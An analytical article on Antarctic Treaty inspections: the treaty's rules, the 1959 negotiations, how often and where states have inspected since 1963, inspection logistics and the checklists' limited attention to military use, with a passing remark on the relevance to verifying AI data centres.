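# Antarctic Treaty inspections as a check on peaceful use

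## What the treaty forbids and what inspectors may do

The Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), all twelve had scientists working in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. The treaty came into force on 23 June 1961, and many other states have joined since. It applies to everything south of 60 degrees south latitude, including ice shelves.

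Certain members of the treaty may send their own inspectors into any station in Antarctica at any time, without showing grounds for suspicion. No international agency polices the treaty. How much these visits can prove about peaceful use also matters for AI data centres, where rival governments have their own reasons to distrust one another.

### The prohibitions

Under Article I, Antarctica "shall be used for peaceful purposes only". The article bans "any measures of a military nature", such as military bases and fortifications, military manoeuvres, and the testing of any type of weapon. The list is open-ended, and the treaty does not define "peaceful purposes". A fortified gun position is plainly illegal, but a satellite ground station used by both glaciologists and a navy is harder to classify, and the treaty has no specific rule for such dual-use equipment.

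The second paragraph of Article I permits military personnel and equipment in support of scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. Several countries could not have run their expeditions without military support. The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) records an American proposal to widen this permission. Paul Daniels, the American special adviser on Antarctica, told the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, that the US scientific programme depended on a clause of this kind. The American draft referred to peaceful *scientific* purposes, but Daniels now wanted to drop the word "scientific", partly so that soldiers could serve as inspectors. Menshikov remarked that this seemed "new" but gave no sign of disagreement.

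The treaty allows military personnel and equipment in Antarctica for peaceful purposes, which makes an inspector's task much harder. The presence of uniforms, naval ships or military transport aircraft at a station is not evidence of a breach. The inspector has to judge what the people and equipment are there to do, which is much less visible than whether they are military.

Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Article I already rules out weapons tests, so the ban on explosions mainly ruled out civil uses, such as blasting out a harbour. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) recounts how Argentina did more than any other delegation to secure it. The conference papers show that a weaker version was under discussion in early November 1959. Australia and Argentina had jointly proposed to forbid non-military detonations and waste disposal "except after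 prior notice to and consultation among" the parties. According to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, the Soviet Union wanted to delete the exception because it would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. The second objection has some force, because if some nuclear explosions were legal, inspectors who found a nuclear device would have to work out what its owner meant to do with it. Argentina itself preferred a total ban, as did Chile for nuclear tests, and New Zealand put a complete prohibition first among four options. The final text has no exception for notice and consultation, but it does allow the rules of a later nuclear agreement to apply in Antarctica if all the states with a vote under the treaty have joined that agreement.

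Musto notes that the treaty still allowed peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and in the 1960s the US Navy ran a small reactor at McMurdo, the main American station.

### Who may inspect, and where

Article VII gives the right to inspect to the consultative parties, the states entitled to take part in meetings held under Article IX. The twelve original signatories have this status permanently. A state that joined later has it only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for instance by setting up a station or sending an expedition. There were 29 consultative parties in 2026. They gather each year at the Consultative Meeting, which decides by consensus and receives the inspectors' reports. Members without consultative status must open their stations to inspection but have no right to inspect anyone else's.

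Under the first paragraph of Article VII, a consultative party may appoint its own nationals as inspectors, whom the treaty calls "observers". It must give their names to the other consultative parties and tell them when an appointment ends. The paragraph has no procedure for other states to object to an observer, and it does not require the inspecting state to announce where or when its observers will go.

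The second paragraph gives each observer "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". The third requires all stations, installations and equipment there to be open to inspection at all times. Ships and aircraft must be open to inspection only at points where they load or unload cargo or people, so inspectors may inspect a supply ship while it unloads at the ice edge but not once it is under way.

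This gap is deliberate. Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas, even within the treaty area. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for the US delegation in October 1959, lists the exclusion of the high seas among the provisions the delegation should strongly support. Musto points out that the law of the sea allows nuclear transit through these waters. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles could cross the Southern Ocean without breaking the treaty, and no observer would have a right to board it.

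The fourth paragraph allows any consultative party to carry out aerial observation at any time, anywhere over the continent. This right belongs to the state itself, and a designated observer need not be on board.

The fifth paragraph of Article VII requires every member, consultative or not, to give advance notice. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, divide this duty into three parts. A state must tell the others beforehand about all expeditions by its ships or nationals, or setting out from its territory; all stations its nationals occupy; and any military personnel or equipment it means to bring in for research or other peaceful purposes. Inspectors can then compare these notices with what they find. A state may send soldiers to Antarctica for such purposes, but failing to declare them breaches Article VII even if their work is peaceful.

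Under Article VIII, inspectors and their staff answer only to the courts of their own country while carrying out their functions in Antarctica. Without this rule, an American observer who forced a locked door at a station on ice claimed by Australia might be tried in an Australian court, and the case would immediately become a dispute over whether Australia owned the ice. The National Academies describe the rule as a way to minimise the risk of conflict. They also note that the treaty does not provide for multilateral inspections. States do send joint teams, but each observer acts for a government. *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, an early comparison put online by Cambridge University Press in 2017, contrasts these national teams with the international teams the nuclear agency sends to check that nuclear materials are used peacefully.

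### Papers and records

Article VII opens places and equipment to inspection but does not mention documents. This omission caused trouble within months of the treaty's entry into force. In October 1961 the US Navy asked the State Department what its crews should do about classified papers if foreign observers came aboard. One of its ships, the USS *Arneb*, was carrying such papers on the Antarctic run. The Navy had already reduced the cipher equipment on ships likely to be inspected, leaving only items that foreigners could see without lasting harm. For ordinary secret papers, it wanted a ruling that observers could confirm that they were papers but not examine them further.

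In *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, Owen (1961) proposed that observers have no right to examine the contents of written material, that American personnel stop them from trying, and that stations and ships keep only an essential minimum of classified documents. George Owen, the State Department's special assistant for Antarctica, sent the draft to the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for its agreement and called the question one of the first instances of "inspection law". When the treaty was signed, Time had told its readers that an observer could go anywhere in Antarctica "to look at anything". Under Owen's draft, an observer could perhaps look inside a filing cabinet but could not read the files. The draft was only a proposal, but it shows the government that had pressed hardest for inspection looking for ways to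 limit what a Soviet observer could learn.

The treaty's members adopted the Environmental Protocol in 1991, and it came into force in 1998. It gives inspectors access to some files and has its own inspection clause. Under the clause, reproduced in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 14*, consultative parties "shall arrange" inspections, individually or collectively, whereas Article VII of the treaty only gave them the right to. These inspections are meant to protect the environment and ensure compliance with the Protocol. The Consultative Meeting may also designate observers itself, under procedures that it had not settled when the Protocol was signed. This would allow for inspectors who do not act for a single government.

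Under Article 14, members must also cooperate fully with observers and show them the records that the Protocol requires stations to keep. The inspecting state must send its report to the country it inspected, which may comment. The report and comments then go to all members and to the next Consultative Meeting, and are later made public. These rules help an inspector find out where a station's waste oil went, but they are much less useful to one who has doubts about a radio antenna, because the right to see records covers only environmental records. Article VII still governs inspections for military activity, and it does not mention records.

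### How the clause was negotiated

The first obstacle to an inspection system in Antarctica was disputed sovereignty. Seven states claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported in October 1959 that three of the four active Soviet bases stood on territory claimed by Australia. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union recognised anyone's claim. An inspection could therefore harm either side's legal position. If a claimant admitted foreign inspectors as of right, it might seem to give up its sovereignty, and if the inspectors asked for its permission, they might seem to acknowledge that sovereignty.

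Article IV freezes the territorial claims. Nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. An inspection therefore does not affect who owns the ground beneath the station. The freeze was hard to negotiate. On 16 October 1959, the second day of the Washington conference, the French delegation brought a draft that omitted the paragraph providing that signing the treaty did not amount to recognising other states' claims. The Americans replied that they considered the paragraph essential, as Phleger (1959) reported to the Secretary of State in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*.

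*Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59* (2009) dates the twelve governments' preliminary negotiations from May 1958 to October 1959 and traces the origins of the draft treaty to them. Washington's motives were partly military. According to Musto, American officials feared that the Soviet Union might soon place nuclear weapons on the continent. The US State Department position paper therefore made it a condition of signing that the treaty contain "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica". Neither reports from an international body nor a system in which other members had to approve each visit would have met that condition. Article VII gave the Americans that right, and gave the Soviet Union the same right over American stations.

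Moscow's consent was less predictable. The Soviet government had rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial photography in 1955, and at the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, which began in October 1958, it was resisting on-site inspection as a cover for spying. It accepted inspection in Antarctica with little apparent resistance. The two sides had been discussing a limit on the number of observers, but on 28 April 1959 Daniels and a Soviet embassy official, Yuri Filippov, agreed that dropping the limit might suit them both. At the lunch two weeks later, Menshikov said that he did not at that time foresee major difficulties over the inspection article. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments still disagreed only about which states could join the treaty and how to settle disputes.

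Geography probably explains much of this. Antarctic inspectors would never enter Soviet territory, and a research station held few secrets as sensitive as those of a missile factory in the Urals. The American memoranda may also make the process look smoother than it was, since most of them date from its last months. *Inspections in Antarctica* (1971), an early study of the system, refers to "major problems" in the negotiations that led to the inspection article.

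The Eisenhower administration at first valued Antarctica's isolation because, as Musto explains, arms control there seemed unlikely to affect disarmament talks elsewhere. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, came to expect more of the treaty. Testifying before Congress in favour of ratification, he called it "a precedent in disarmament" and predicted that it would provide valuable practical experience in inspection. He also believed that the United States, which was demanding verified arms control elsewhere, would lose credibility if it rejected a treaty that provided for it.

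Senator Engle called the treaty a betrayal of American interests and a triumph for the Soviet Union, according to Myhre's *Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meetings*. The Foreign Relations Committee nevertheless approved it unanimously on 21 June 1960, a week after its hearing, and the United States ratified it on 18 August.

The US State Department's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty*, held in Buenos Aires in July 1962, describes the Soviet diplomats as friendly and cooperative but notes that they had until then avoided mentioning the inspection provisions. At that meeting one Soviet delegate did mention them, calling the exchange of information under Article VII a "political" topic because it was tied to the inspection system. The first inspections followed in 1963.

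## How often the right has been used since 1963

By December 2026, consultative parties had carried out at least 63 inspections in Antarctica, about one a year since New Zealand made the first in 1963. Published totals range from 52 to 386, largely because some count inspections and others count site visits. An inspection is a whole campaign by one or more states, and a site visit is the examination of a single station, ship, hut or protected area during that campaign.

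### Reconciling the totals

The treaty's secretariat keeps a public database of inspections, according to the Australian Parliament's *Upholding principles of Antarctic Treaty System*. The lowest total comes from the Republic of Korea's *Rethinking Antarctic Treaty inspections* (2016), a paper for that year's Consultative Meeting. Working from the meeting's database, South Korean officials found 52 inspections up to the end of the 2014/15 season, with 23 consultative parties taking part. (A season is one southern summer, so it runs across two calendar years.)

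*Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by the former American diplomat William Muntean, cites the secretariat for a later total of 60 inspections up to February 2020. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the paper in early 2024. The two totals are compatible. The difference between them implies eight inspections in five seasons, and Australia and the United States alone account for three of those.

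At least three more inspections have followed. In December 2023 Australian inspectors visited two stations and a French supply ship, as the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections December 2023* records. Polar Journal, a news site, reported that France and Australia inspected each other's stations that season, with Australia visiting Dumont d'Urville, the main French coastal station, and France visiting Casey. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2025) listed inspections among the topics of that year's Consultative Meeting in Milan but did not name a new one. The United States then inspected several stations in January 2026. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), issued after that year's meeting, welcomed the American report and mentioned no other. These three inspections bring the total to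 63, which is a minimum because a communiqué need not mention every inspection.

In *The utility of inspections*, Harding, Strachan and Innes (2016), three postgraduate students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, count 386 "inspections" since 1962, again by 23 parties. They were almost certainly counting site visits. Divided among the 52 inspections in the South Korean paper, 386 visits average about seven sites per inspection, close to what a normal trip covers. The American team of 2020 went to five sites, and an Australian team in the same season went to six. A few trips cover far more. In February 2005 a British, Peruvian and Australian team visited 14 working stations, eight closed ones and five historic sites on the Antarctic Peninsula, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*.

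*Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal Antarctic Science, describes ten years of inspections in which teams from 15 countries visited more than 50 stations, 10 ships, 13 historic monuments and 8 protected areas. Site visits therefore include many places where nobody lives or works, and a visit to an explorer's hut counts the same as a visit to a large station with an airfield and a satellite dish.

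### How the pace has changed

By CSIS's count, states carried out 13inspections before 1985, or roughly three every five years. From 1985 to February 2020 they carried out 47, more than twice the earlier rate. The number of countries taking part also rose, from 12 in the treaty's first three decades to 22 in the next three.

Part of the increase must come from the growing number of consultative parties, such as China, which gained that status in 1985. The Environmental Protocol also gave states a second reason to inspect. Harding and colleagues describe the early inspections as focused on demilitarisation and the later ones as a systematic check on environmental impact. The emphasis began to change before the Protocol took effect. When the United Kingdom, Italy and Korea jointly inspected Antarctic facilities in early 1993, they paid particular attention to its provisions. The doubling of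 the inspection rate after 1985 is therefore poor evidence that states doubled their efforts to detect military activity.

Inspections then seem to have stopped for nearly four years, from February 2020 to December 2023. The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the start of this gap, but not for the slow recovery. Three known inspections in almost seven years is a lower rate than before 1985, even though there are now more stations and more states with the right to inspect them.

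### Which states inspect

Three states have carried out a large share of the inspections. The table below combines national totals with figures from *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), a working paper by the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States that lists the states taking part in inspections since 1998. It also draws on the Australian Antarctic Division, which runs Australia's polar programme. A joint inspection counts once for every state that took part, so the rows cannot be added up to give the number of inspections.

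| State | Inspections | Where, and with whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 by early 2024, then one in January 2026 | Several regions; two with Russia | CSIS; Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Australia | 12 by December 2023 | East Antarctica, the Ross Sea, Dronning Maud Land and the Peninsula | Australian Antarctic Division |
| United Kingdom | 8 by early 2024, covering 138 sites | Six inside its own claim; seven with other states | CSIS |
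| Argentina | 6 by early 2024 | All inside its own claim; three with Chile | CSIS |
| Chile | 6 by early 2024 | All inside its own claim; three with Argentina | CSIS |
| France | 2 from 1998 to early 2017, then one in 2023/24 | The latest in exchange with Australia | Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States; Polar Journal |
| Germany, New Zealand, Norway | 2 each from 1998 to early 2017 | | Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States |
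| China | 2 (1990 and 2015) | | CSIS |
| Russia | 2 (January and December 2012) | Both with the United States | CSIS |
| Nine other states | 1 each from 1998 to early 2017 | | Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States |

British teams and their partners visited 138 sites, a large number for so few inspections. That is more than a third of all site visits, if CSIS and the Canterbury students define a site in the same way. The United States has inspected more often but usually visits fewer sites each time. Its share of inspections has also fallen, from eight of the 13 before 1985 to nine of the 47 between then and February 2020.

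Even the American total is uncertain. When the 2020 inspection ended, HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* called it the fifteenth American inspection of foreign research stations. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, calls the January 2026 inspection the sixteenth, but his article for CSIS two years earlier had already put the American total at 17.

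A visit in 2005 may explain part of the difference. The three-country working paper lists an American inspection that year, and CSIS says the United States, Britain and New Zealand inspected protected areas in 2005. But when the U.S. State Department reported on its 2006 inspection, it dated the previous one to 2001. The department may have left out the 2005 visit because it was counting only inspections of stations. That would still leave one inspection unexplained.

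The United States and its allies have done most of the inspecting, while China and Russia have used the right far less than their presence in Antarctica would suggest. China has five stations, and only Argentina, Chile and Russia have more. CSIS suggests that the Soviet Union's general opposition to inspections made it less willing to inspect American stations during the Cold War. The U.S. State Department (2012) described the US-Russian inspection of January 2012 as the first joint inspection by either country. The two countries carried out another joint inspection that December but have not done so since.

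### Where inspectors go

Inspectors visit the Antarctic Peninsula most often. It extends towards South America and is the easiest part of the continent to reach. The Republic of Korea cites King George Island, near the Peninsula's tip, as a typical target for an easy inspection. Dronning Maud Land, on the side of Antarctica facing Africa, is the second most visited region. It is remote but has good air links between its stations. According to the German Environment Agency, a joint German and South African team visited four stations there on a single trip.

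Territorial claims add to this concentration. CSIS finds that claimant states generally inspect the areas they claim, partly because they already have transport and experience there and partly because they want to know what other countries are doing in territory they consider their own. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap on the Peninsula, so three active inspecting states take the closest interest in the stations that are also the easiest to reach. Australia tends to inspect East Antarctica, where it has a claim, but it has also sent teams to the Ross Sea and the Peninsula.

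Inspections become expensive away from the Peninsula. Australia's observers travelled 10,000 kilometres for their 2020 inspection, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. The four observers needed four weeks, from 5 January to 2 February, to examine six stations. The American team that season spent only five days inspecting, but it travelled on the Coast Guard icebreaker *Polar Star*, and few countries have such a ship.

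According to the South Korean paper, an inspection can last from a week to a few months, and trips by ship usually take longer than trips by air. A state typically sends at least three people from its foreign ministry, environment ministry and research institutions. In the 2017 working paper, France cited the cost of logistics, access to ships and aircraft, and the difficulty of finding qualified people with enough time as hurdles. A country without its own polar transport may be able to inspect only by travelling on someone else's ship or aircraft.

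Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, write that these logistical constraints are why inspectors rarely visit many facilities and have never visited some. They add that weather is often a big factor in whether an inspection succeeds. They suggest more aerial inspection, which states seldom use. Australia tried it in January 2010 at Molodezhnaya, an old Russian station in East Antarctica. The flight helped somewhat, but observers in an aircraft cannot enter buildings or question staff. No inspector examined Molodezhnaya on the ground between 1983 and 2020, when the Australians returned.

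Inspectors can travel a long way and learn very little. In 2010 Australian inspectors were the first to inspect Soyuz, a Russian camp 422 kilometres from Australia's Davis station, and found nobody there, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia makes flying inspections*.

Better coordination would avoid some duplicated effort. On 5 January 2020 Australian inspectors visited South Korea's Jang Bogo station and the Chinese station then under construction on Inexpressible Island, both on the Ross Sea. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* covers both visits. Nobody had inspected either site before, and the American team inspected both again about a month later. Two independent inspections of a new Chinese station may well be worthwhile, but other stations had by then gone decades without any.

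### The stations that inspectors had missed

The 2017 working paper lists about 40 facilities that no inspector had visited since 1998, when the Environmental Protocol came into force. Most are summer stations, field camps or refuges, and some had stood unused for years. In the discussion that led to the paper, Australia argued that states should spend their limited resources on major facilities, and France said that a lack of earlier inspections could not be the only reason for choosing a site.

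Only five of the facilities were year-round stations: Belgrano II and Orcadas (Argentina), Dumont d'Urville (France), and Mirny and Progress (Russia). Inspectors had been to four of them before 1998, but they had never inspected Progress, which opened in 1989.

Inspectors have since closed some of these gaps. In December 2023, Australia's team went to Dumont d'Urville, for the first time since 1995, and to nearby Robert Guillard, a French and Italian station at Cap Prud'homme that was also on the list. The American inspection of January 2026 covered Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, a coastal area of East Antarctica. The Russian station there is Progress, so this was probably its first inspection, 37 years after it opened. A US-Russian team had inspected the Chinese and Indian stations in the same hills in 2012, but Russia could hardly have inspected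 its own station independently.

The Australian and American inspections since 2017 did not include Mirny, Orcadas, Belgrano II or Kunlun. No inspector from any country appears to have reached Kunlun by December 2026.

Kunlun is the most important station that has not been inspected. China opened it in 2009 as a summer station at Dome A, more than 4,000 metres above sea level and over 1,000 kilometres from the coast. An inspecting state would need to fly a team to one of the coldest places on Earth during the few weeks when the station is occupied, or send it overland by tractor. The lack of an inspection is also unusual among China's stations. Great Wall is on King George Island, where inspections are easiest. Inspectors went to Zhongshan, on the coast, in 2012 and 2026, and to Taishan, inland, in 2020.

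Australian and American inspectors both visited China's fifth station, Qinling, on Inexpressible Island in 2020, when it was still a building site. China opened the station in February 2024. Neither country has reported going back, but Qinling counts as an inspected station in a database.

### How long a station waits

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the average interval between visits. If the Canterbury figure of 386 covers the 54 seasons from 1962/63 to 2015/16, inspectors made about seven site visits a season:

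386 ÷ 54 ≈ 7.1

The number of places to visit depends on what counts as a facility. COMNAP's *Antarctic Facilities Information*, from the council of national Antarctic programme managers, covers both year-round and seasonal facilities. With 80 as a round number, the average wait is:

80 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 11 years

Even if inspectors chose sites at random, an average wait of about 11 years would leave about four in ten facilities without a visit for a decade. This average is also too low, because it counts every site visit as a visit to one of the 80 facilities. About half the sites on the 2005 joint inspection were closed stations or historic remains. If that were typical, the average wait for a working facility would double to about 22 years.

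The uneven distribution of inspections among stations matters more. If 20 easily reached stations received five of the seven visits each season and the other 60 shared the remaining two, an easily reached station would be inspected every four years on average, and a remote one every 30. These shares are invented, but stations on King George Island are inspected more often than Kunlun.

The rate of inspection has also fallen well below its half-century average. In the six seasons from 2020/21 to 2025/26, Australia is known to have inspected two stations and a ship, France at least one station, and the United States at least four. That is about eight site visits, or 1.3 a season. At that pace, each of 80 facilities would be inspected once every 60 years on average. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since published accounts may omit some visits, but it would have to be several times higher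 to bring the interval back to 11 years.

Any such average is a poor measure of the chance of catching a violation, because a government hiding military work in Antarctica could choose a site that inspectors rarely visit. Published reports show where inspectors usually go, so it would have good reason to choose somewhere like Dome A over King George Island. It could not be certain that nobody would come, but it would know that few states could get a team there.

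## How an inspection is carried out

The Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors access to every station but no instructions on how to inspect one. The procedure comes from the practice of the states that inspect most often and a few non-binding texts of the Consultative Meeting.

### Naming the inspectors

The inspecting state first gives the other consultative parties its inspectors' names. In 2006 the United States sent the names by diplomatic note on 27 October, sixteen days before its team sailed from Chile, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Report of Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* (2006). Australia named its team through the treaty's secretariat on 20 December 2019, in line with a decision of that year's Consultative Meeting. Its inspectors entered their first station sixteen days later, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic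 Treaty Inspections* (2020).

The list of inspectors' names does not include an itinerary. Before its inspection in early 2020, the United States told the other parties which agency each inspector worked for but not the team's destinations or aims, according to CSIS. Even so, a government that receives a list in December knows that inspectors will be in Antarctica that season and can warn all its stations.

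### Who goes

Inspection teams are small. Australia sent four people in 2020: the head of its Antarctic Division, a foreign ministry lawyer, a policy adviser and a field leader. The American team of 2006 had six members, from the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Science Foundation. Its deputy leader was a naval officer. Two of the three British inspectors in 1993 were also naval officers. One of them commanded HMS *Endurance*, the ship that carried the team, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Report of a Joint Inspection under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* (1994).

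The 2017 working paper by the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States summarises governments' views on the ideal inspection team. Norway was reluctant to define one, and the United Kingdom did not want to prescribe its make-up. The skills governments mentioned include treaty law, environmental impact, fuel and sewage systems, polar science, first aid and photography. Five governments, including the United Kingdom, would generally expect a team to have an environmental expert, an operations manager, a scientist and a policy or legal expert.

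The list omits weapons, electronics and military communications. A team with only the listed skills could recognise a corroded fuel tank more easily than work out what a satellite dish was for. The American team of 2020 included national security experts from the State Department and the Coast Guard, but by CSIS's count the only other American inspection since 2013 had none.

Language also limits what inspectors can learn. France and the United States thought at least one inspector should speak the language of the station's staff, and South Africa suggested a translator as an alternative. Argentina saw language as one reason for joint teams. It also thought joint teams might spread inspections more evenly across the continent. One state could provide the transport, it suggested, while another did the research and drafted the report. South Africa added that a joint team would be more objective.

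A state usually joins a joint inspection team by invitation. Tom Maggs, an Australian environmental manager, joined the British-led inspection of 2005 this way. He writes in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Antarctic Peninsula under the microscope* that inspectors also learn from other countries' solutions to shared problems and can use those solutions in their own programmes.

Joint teams have drawbacks too. Australia warned that they are often harder to plan, and Germany wanted no more than three states in a team. The United States said that early planning could bring in more countries, but that the right to make surprise inspections limits how much a state can tell others in advance. A joint team may also end up inspecting its own members' stations. The 1993 inspection covered 16 stations, of which five were British and one was South Korean, and three of the five inspectors at the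 British stations were British themselves.

According to CSIS, American negotiators insisted on the right to inspect alone because inspecting with several other countries had been difficult during the Korean War.

### Choosing, studying and reaching the sites

Inspecting states choose sites for a mixture of reasons. In 2020 the Americans went to the Ross Sea largely because South Korea, Italy and China had all built there since the last American inspection of the area. Some of their interest was practical, as the runway Italy was building could serve aircraft unable to land at McMurdo in bad weather, and American officials wanted to know what help the neighbouring stations might need in an emergency. Security was more prominent in January 2026. Muntean, who led the 2020 team, writes that the latest inspection was meant to answer questions about potential threats to American national security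 interests.

Inspectors then read what they can about each site, usually in earlier inspection reports, the information exchange system, environmental assessments and the databases of the national Antarctic programmes. France asked in 2017 how inspectors could get access to some of these databases, and Australia thought that satellite images might help with planning. Inspectors can then compare what they find at the site with what they have read. At Jang Bogo, for instance, the Australians could check the buildings and equipment against South Korea's own environmental evaluation of the station.

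Inspectors often depend on other governments for travel. They can hardly arrive unannounced when they need transport or lodging from the people they are inspecting. In 2020 the Australian inspectors flew to McMurdo with the American programme, which then took them to an Italian airstrip. The Italian programme housed them and provided helicopters for visits to the Korean, Chinese and German sites. They used an Australian aircraft for the later flights, but at Molodezhnaya the Russian expedition housed them and drove them to and from the airstrip. Bad weather helped stretch that visit to more than a week. Belarus, whose station was also being inspected, provided transport across the snow from Molodezhnaya.

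Even a state with its own ship may not reach every site. The 2006 American team travelled on a research vessel, the *Laurence M. Gould*, but heavy ice kept the team from reaching Argentina's San Martín station. It also had to skip a Spanish station that had not yet opened for the summer.

### Notice to the station

Inspectors may legally arrive without warning, because Article VII gives them access "at any time", but they usually call ahead. The 2020 American team gave the stations about 36 hours' notice, which CSIS describes as a "customary courtesy". In 2006, Rothera, a large British station, received about three days' notice. The U.S. Department of State explains that this was a day more than usual, because heavy ice made earlier coordination advisable.

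Press and McGee attribute the custom of giving notice to concern for the inspectors' safety. Notice also reduces disruption to a station's work and the risk of a transport emergency, but it can be hard to give. In 2006 the American team had modern radio equipment and the official directory of station contacts but still struggled to reach stations, partly because the directory contained errors. In its report, the team recommended that COMNAP, the council of national programme managers, call or e-mail every listed contact once a year to check the entries.

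Governments disagreed in 2017 about how much weight to give the courtesy of advance notice. South Africa saw a problem if inspectors could not reach a station to say how many people were coming and when, since staff might be unavailable. Australia thought that contact beforehand could be important "in some cases", for safety, to avoid a clash with other work or to arrange local transport. The United States stressed that inspecting without notice should remain an option, and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an environmental group that attends the Consultative Meeting, agreed. The 2017 working paper records no objection to the legal right itself.

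A "surprise" inspection may come with some warning. CSIS calls the 2020 American visit to China's building site a surprise, although the people there had notice that the team was coming.

Staff could not hide a large antenna or a new building in two days, but they could lock away papers, move small equipment or switch a receiver to a different task. With dual-use equipment, such changes could remove the evidence an inspector needs.

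### At the station

The Australian inspection of Jang Bogo on 5 January 2020 began with a presentation by the station leader, Tae Jin Choi. Choi and the technical staff then showed the inspectors the control room, laboratories, living quarters, medical suite, generators, workshops and warehouses, followed by the fuel tanks, helipads and vehicles outside. The visit took a morning, and that afternoon the team inspected the Chinese site on Inexpressible Island, about 35 kilometres away.

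Most visits last several hours. The 1993 team spent between four and six hours at each site, and the Americans spent about seven at Rothera in 2006. In 2010, however, Australian inspectors and their aircrew stayed at Japan's Syowa station for three days, according to the Australian Antarctic Division.

Inspectors learn much of what they report by asking. At Rothera, the station manager told the American inspectors that there were no firearms, and they noticed none. He also said the station kept explosives for seismic research, locked away and separate from the detonators. Two members of the Royal Navy helped with radio communications in the summer, and two from the Royal Air Force set up and maintained communications equipment. According to the report, station staff said that Rothera kept no military equipment. With a few hours to cover 16 buildings, the inspectors could check only part of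 that statement.

Inspectors can still record very fine detail. At Faraday, another British station, the 1993 team recorded one Lee-Enfield rifle with no more than 50 rounds, used to put down injured animals. The base commander kept the bolt and ammunition secure.

The British government argued in 2017 that inspectors should follow a station's health and safety rules only if those rules do not restrict where they can go. Inspectors have less freedom on a ship, because they need the master's consent to board one that is not loading or unloading, or that sails under the flag of a state outside the treaty. The 1993 team obtained consent for the first inspections of tourist ships, and the Americans also obtained consent to inspect tourist ships in 2006.

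### The checklists

In the early 1990s the Consultative Meeting decided that an agreed list of questions would make inspections better and their reports easier to compare. The United States and Chile had already used their own lists. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Checklists Used by the United Kingdom/Italy/South Korea Antarctic Treaty Joint Inspection Team* (1994) reproduces three more, which Britain, Italy and South Korea wrote for their joint inspection. The list for permanent stations was a form to fill in. It covered the proportion of military to civilian staff, the type and bore of any firearms, and new communications equipment not included in an existing exchange of information between national programmes.

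Resolution 5 of 1995 recommended four common checklists for permanent stations, ships, abandoned stations and waste dumps. *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* reprints them with a 1996 addition that adapts the station list for remote field camps. The checklists are voluntary. Under the resolution, inspectors should not use them as a questionnaire, and their reports should separate what they observed from what they took from documents.

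The station checklist of 1995 has 111 numbered items. Nine of them have a fairly direct bearing on military use:

| Subject | What inspectors record | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms and explosives | Number, type and purpose of firearms and ammunition; amount, type and use of explosives; storage and disposal | 3 |
| Military support | Any military support to the station; military equipment held there | 2 |
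| Control of the station | Responsible agencies or ministries | 1 |
| Radioactive material | Advance notice, use and control of radio-isotopes | 1 |
| Antennas | Major aerial systems | 1 |
| Communications | Communication facilities | 1 |
| **All items bearing on military use** | | **9 (8%)** |
| Environment and safety | Fuel, chemicals, medical facilities, emergencies, impact assessment, wildlife, waste, protected areas | 51 (46%) |
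| Everything else | Staff numbers, buildings, transport, science, power, water, tourism and so on | 51 (46%) |

The inspection checklist has 15 items on waste management, three times as many as on firearms, explosives and military support combined. One of the waste items covers the disposal of radioactive material, along with many other wastes. The line between military and other items is debatable, since an airstrip or an aircraft can also have a military use. The number of items is also a poor guide to how much time inspectors spend on each subject, since a single piece of military equipment could take longer to examine than all the waste.

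The gaps in the military items matter more than the number of items. The 1995 list has no item for the proportion of military to civilian staff, which the 1993 form had covered. Its entry on communications reads only "Communication facilities". Inspectors who follow the list would record that a station has a satellite link, but the list does not prompt them to find out what data the link carries or who receives the data.

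The Consultative Meeting revised the checklists in Resolution 3 of 2010, so this count applies only to the 1995 version. Inspectors can also depart from the list. The Australians used the 2010 version "in part" in 2020, and several governments stressed in 2017 that a checklist should not restrict what an inspection covers. France pointed out that the station checklist went beyond the Environmental Protocol in places, for example on telecommunications, but telecommunications are among the first things that an inspector checking for military use would want to examine.

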